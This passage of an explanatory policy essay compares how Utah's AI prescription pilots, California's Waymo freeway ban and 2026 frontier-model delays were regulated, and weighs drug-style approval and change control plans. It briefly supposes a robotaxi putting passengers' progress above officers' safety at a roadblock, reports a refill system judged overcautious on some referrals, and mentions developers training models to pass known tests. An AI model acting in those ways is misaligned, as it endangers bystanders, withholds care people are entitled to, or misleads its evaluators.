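The office recommended a compromise. Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, but a patient may decline both if the company documents why. Requiring access to records would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider.

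The same memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic would have to delete a term of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages, set at the greater of $200 or six months' fees, would no longer apply to the pilot's renewals. The state's later slides list the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on records among the changes made.

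Clinicians' public criticism led to these changes, not any measure in the agreement. Experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. The office argued in the memo that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, yet a few pages later it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic. The board was wrong to think that only suspension would protect patients, but its members' objections probably made the pilot safer.

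### From renewals to first prescriptions

In March, critics objected that nobody planned an independent evaluation. Utah has since begun one, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state's October announcement included outside evaluators. By then Utah had also given Legion Health permission to renew some psychiatric drugs, and it had about 40 more proposals to consider.

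*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three pilots added in October could all eventually provide care without human review. August AI would renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness would design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Nolla's system serves only adults, excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and chooses from pre-approved treatments based on photographs of the face and structured questions.

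Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and policy, had warned of this kind of growth. She considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk, but said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that agreeing to one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended. Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its system writes first prescriptions based on its own diagnosis, while Doctronic's renews prescriptions based on a human doctor's earlier diagnosis.

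On the other hand, the wrong acne cream rarely does lasting damage, so the rule for weighing the two errors would allow release on weaker evidence than for a heart drug. The more worrying mistake is to treat something else as acne. An image system may also be less accurate on some skin tones than on others. If a group makes up 5% of patients, Nolla's first phase would include about five of its members and the first two phases about 30, too few to reveal a difference. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that average could hide poor results in a small group.

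It is also unclear whether Utah has the authority to permit all this. States license doctors, but the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needed federal permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought federal permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That leaves a state office as the main check, and the Associated Press reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the refill programme is a doctor.

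### California's freeway ban

California had more evidence when it restricted Waymo. The company had passed through the state's testing stages, and its cars had a long record of fewer injuries than human-driven cars on city streets. The evidence for freeways was thinner, and Waymo's published comparison excludes them.

Freeway driving had already stopped once in 2026, in May, and resumed in July. The ban of 11 November, after the incident with the construction closure and the highway patrol, did not stop service on city streets. The cars were evidently not ready in July for closures of this kind, even if they were ready for ordinary freeway traffic.

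The department could act on how the cars behaved, without waiting for enough injuries to establish an injury rate. That makes sense when a whole fleet may share a fault, especially when the people most exposed to it are road workers and police officers on foot.

The reason the car tried to pass the officers also matters. It may have mistaken their vehicles for stalled traffic, which would be an ordinary safety failure, or it may have recognised a roadblock and given more weight to keeping its passengers moving, which would be a fault in its moral specification. These failures need different repairs, and only someone with access to the company's logs could determine which one occurred.

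Whether the ban reduced both errors depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a fleet drives 9 million miles a month on city streets and 1 million on freeways. At Waymo's rates, its city driving avoids about 28 injury crashes a month compared with human drivers. Suspending the whole service would lose that benefit, so a freeway ban, which preserves it, is the smaller withholding error.

The case for the ban over leaving the cars alone is less certain, because it depends on how safely humans would drive on the same freeways. If human drivers would cause one injury crash in those million freeway miles and the cars would cause two, the ban prevents one crash a month. If the cars would cause one every two months, the ban adds half a crash a month. Some passengers will also stay in a Waymo and take a longer route through the city, which exposes them and pedestrians to a different risk.

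Either effect is small compared with the 28 crashes, so the department could be cautious about freeways without losing much. The ban was probably right, because a car that drives into a closed work zone might kill several people at once, and an average rate from a few months of driving would not reveal that danger. But nobody has shown that the ban made freeway travel safer.

The more construction zones and emergency scenes the department makes Waymo's cars handle before they return, the more Waymo has to prove. Cars that pass 300 varied closures without a mistake may still fail at up to one in 100, while cars that pass 3,000 may still fail at up to one in 1,000. Waymo can run that many tests cheaply in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulated closures resemble the ones road crews set up.

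### Frontier models in June and July

In the summer of 2026, the United States faced a similar choice about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline temporarily and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out late, both because of security concerns. Critics objected that there was no public standard for release.

Without a public standard, outsiders can't tell what a developer has to show, so they can't judge whether it has shown it. When a model comes back, they don't know whether the developer fixed a fault, the government received better evidence, or officials changed their minds. The next company also has to guess which tests to run, which may delay a model that would have passed. Outsiders can find at least partial answers to such questions in Utah's contract and California's rules.

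There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of what a model can do in an attack could help attackers, and developers who had seen a test's questions might train a model to pass it. But a government can publish a standard and keep the questions secret, as driving examiners do with their routes. For example, the government could state which kinds of attack matter, how much help from a model is too much, and who decides.

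The choice was also harder than the other two. A refill system can be compared with a doctor, and a car with a driver, but no single human job is a baseline for a general-purpose model. Whether a delay prevents harm also depends partly on what other people do with the time. If software companies use it to repair weaknesses, everyone is safer when the model arrives. If they don't, or if attackers soon get a similar model elsewhere, the delay holds back useful work for little gain. Caution had less of a downside, though, because a company can switch a model it hosts off and on again.

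### How far the drug analogy goes

Many proposals for AI regulation are modelled on the FDA. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and may sell its product only if the government grants a licence after seeing the results. They argue that a simple copy of this system would fit frontier AI badly.

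One difficulty in licensing AI systems is deciding what counts as the product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose for a particular disease. A frontier model may be a set of weights, a chatbot built on them, or an agent that another company has built on the chatbot and connected to its customers' email. Different firms may be responsible for each. A licence for the weights would give little assurance about the agent, but licensing every agent would be unmanageable.

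Doctronic's system does not have this problem because it does one job, for a fixed list of drugs, in one state. Waymo's product is nearly as well defined, because its permit specifies where and when the cars may drive. The objection therefore applies to licensing general-purpose models as if they were drugs, but hardly applies to licensing a company's use of one for a particular job.

Carpenter and Ezell also stress that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms from frontier AI, or even list them. A drug trial needs an outcome to measure, such as survival. Utah can count bad drug reactions, and California can count crashes. A regulator can test frontier models for known dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks, but passing shows only that a model lacks the dangers somebody thought to test for. A drug mostly harms those who take it, but harm from a model may spread to people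 who have never used it, and the consent and medical supervision that protect patients would not protect them.

These are serious objections to treating approval as a guarantee of safety, but weaker ones to using it to obtain evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, emphasises this second use in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argues that drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them. The power to refuse market entry therefore produces evidence that nobody would otherwise have paid for. A regulator has the most power to demand this evidence before release, and loses much of that power once people depend on the product.

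Utah's experience supports this only partly. The state knows that doctors wanted more information on 9% of Doctronic's renewals because its agreement requires the company to report such figures every month. Ordinary telehealth services don't publish comparable figures. But Utah didn't require a study of renewals before launch and is collecting the evidence afterwards. This did little harm while doctors still approved every prescription, but it becomes riskier as doctors review fewer renewals and patients come to rely on the service. The record of accelerated approval also gives little reason to expect companies to hurry with studies that might count against them.

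Requiring companies to produce evidence also favors large ones, which can afford studies that small ones can't. A useful system may never appear because its maker couldn't pay to prove that it works. The remedy is to require evidence in proportion to the possible harm, so that an acne cream doesn't need the same trial as a blood thinner.

Some doctors prefer licensing to a process like drug approval. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has proposed that AI systems which act like clinicians should have to meet common standards before they practise, much as doctors do. Utah is considering a version that includes a monitored "digital residency", modelled on the supervised years that follow medical school. A licence suits a system with many tasks better than drug approval does, because it covers general competence. But software can pass a medical exam without having ordinary abilities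 that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused. The exam works for people partly because anyone who can pass it also has those abilities.

### Approving changes in advance

The drug analogy is weakest when it comes to updates. The parties to Doctronic's agreement expect that the company will keep retraining its system and revising its guidelines. The phases advance with the number of patients, and an update does not restart them. Doctors might therefore check one version on 250 patients and another on the next 1,000, and the system could change again after that, when only a sample is reviewed.

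The FDA can authorise changes to AI medical devices in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Normally a maker has to apply again before making a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a plan with its first application, and the FDA reviews the two together. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should have three parts. The first describes the changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the system, test the result and introduce the new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. It cannot use the plan to make a change that falls outside it or fails its tests.

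A hypothetical system finds 90% of tumours in chest scans, and its maker wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan might require a test on 1,000 scans that the system has never processed, and allow the update only if the retrained version still finds at least 90% of tumours and does no worse for women than for men. If it finds 88%, the old version stays in use.

The pass mark has to stay fixed. If each new version were allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the system from 90% to 80% even though every one of them had passed. Testing each version against the original standard prevents this. The maker also needs fresh scans from time to time, since a system repeatedly adjusted to do well on the same 1,000 may do worse on others.

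A plan of this kind works well when everyone agrees what counts as an improvement, but less well for a change to the moral specification. Doctronic may soon face such a change. Its doctors thought that about nine of every 28 referrals were too cautious, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A hypothetical looser setting might spare four of those nine patients an unnecessary appointment, but also approve one of the 19 who needed to see a doctor.

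Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed appointment is compared with an unnecessary one, which accuracy tests can't settle. The answer also depends on the drug. Four saved appointments may well justify one missed check on an allergy tablet, but not on a blood thinner. Some doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care, so they would object to a less cautious setting even if every renewal were correct. The state has written that it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious. Under a change control plan, the office could give the company advance permission to improve how the system reads labels or checks for interactions, but the office would still decide on any change to how cautious the system is.

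Such a plan would be much harder to write for frontier models. The maker of a scan reader can list the changes it expects and test them against one purpose, but developers of general-purpose models often learn what a new version can do only after training it. The most important change may therefore be one that no plan could have described.
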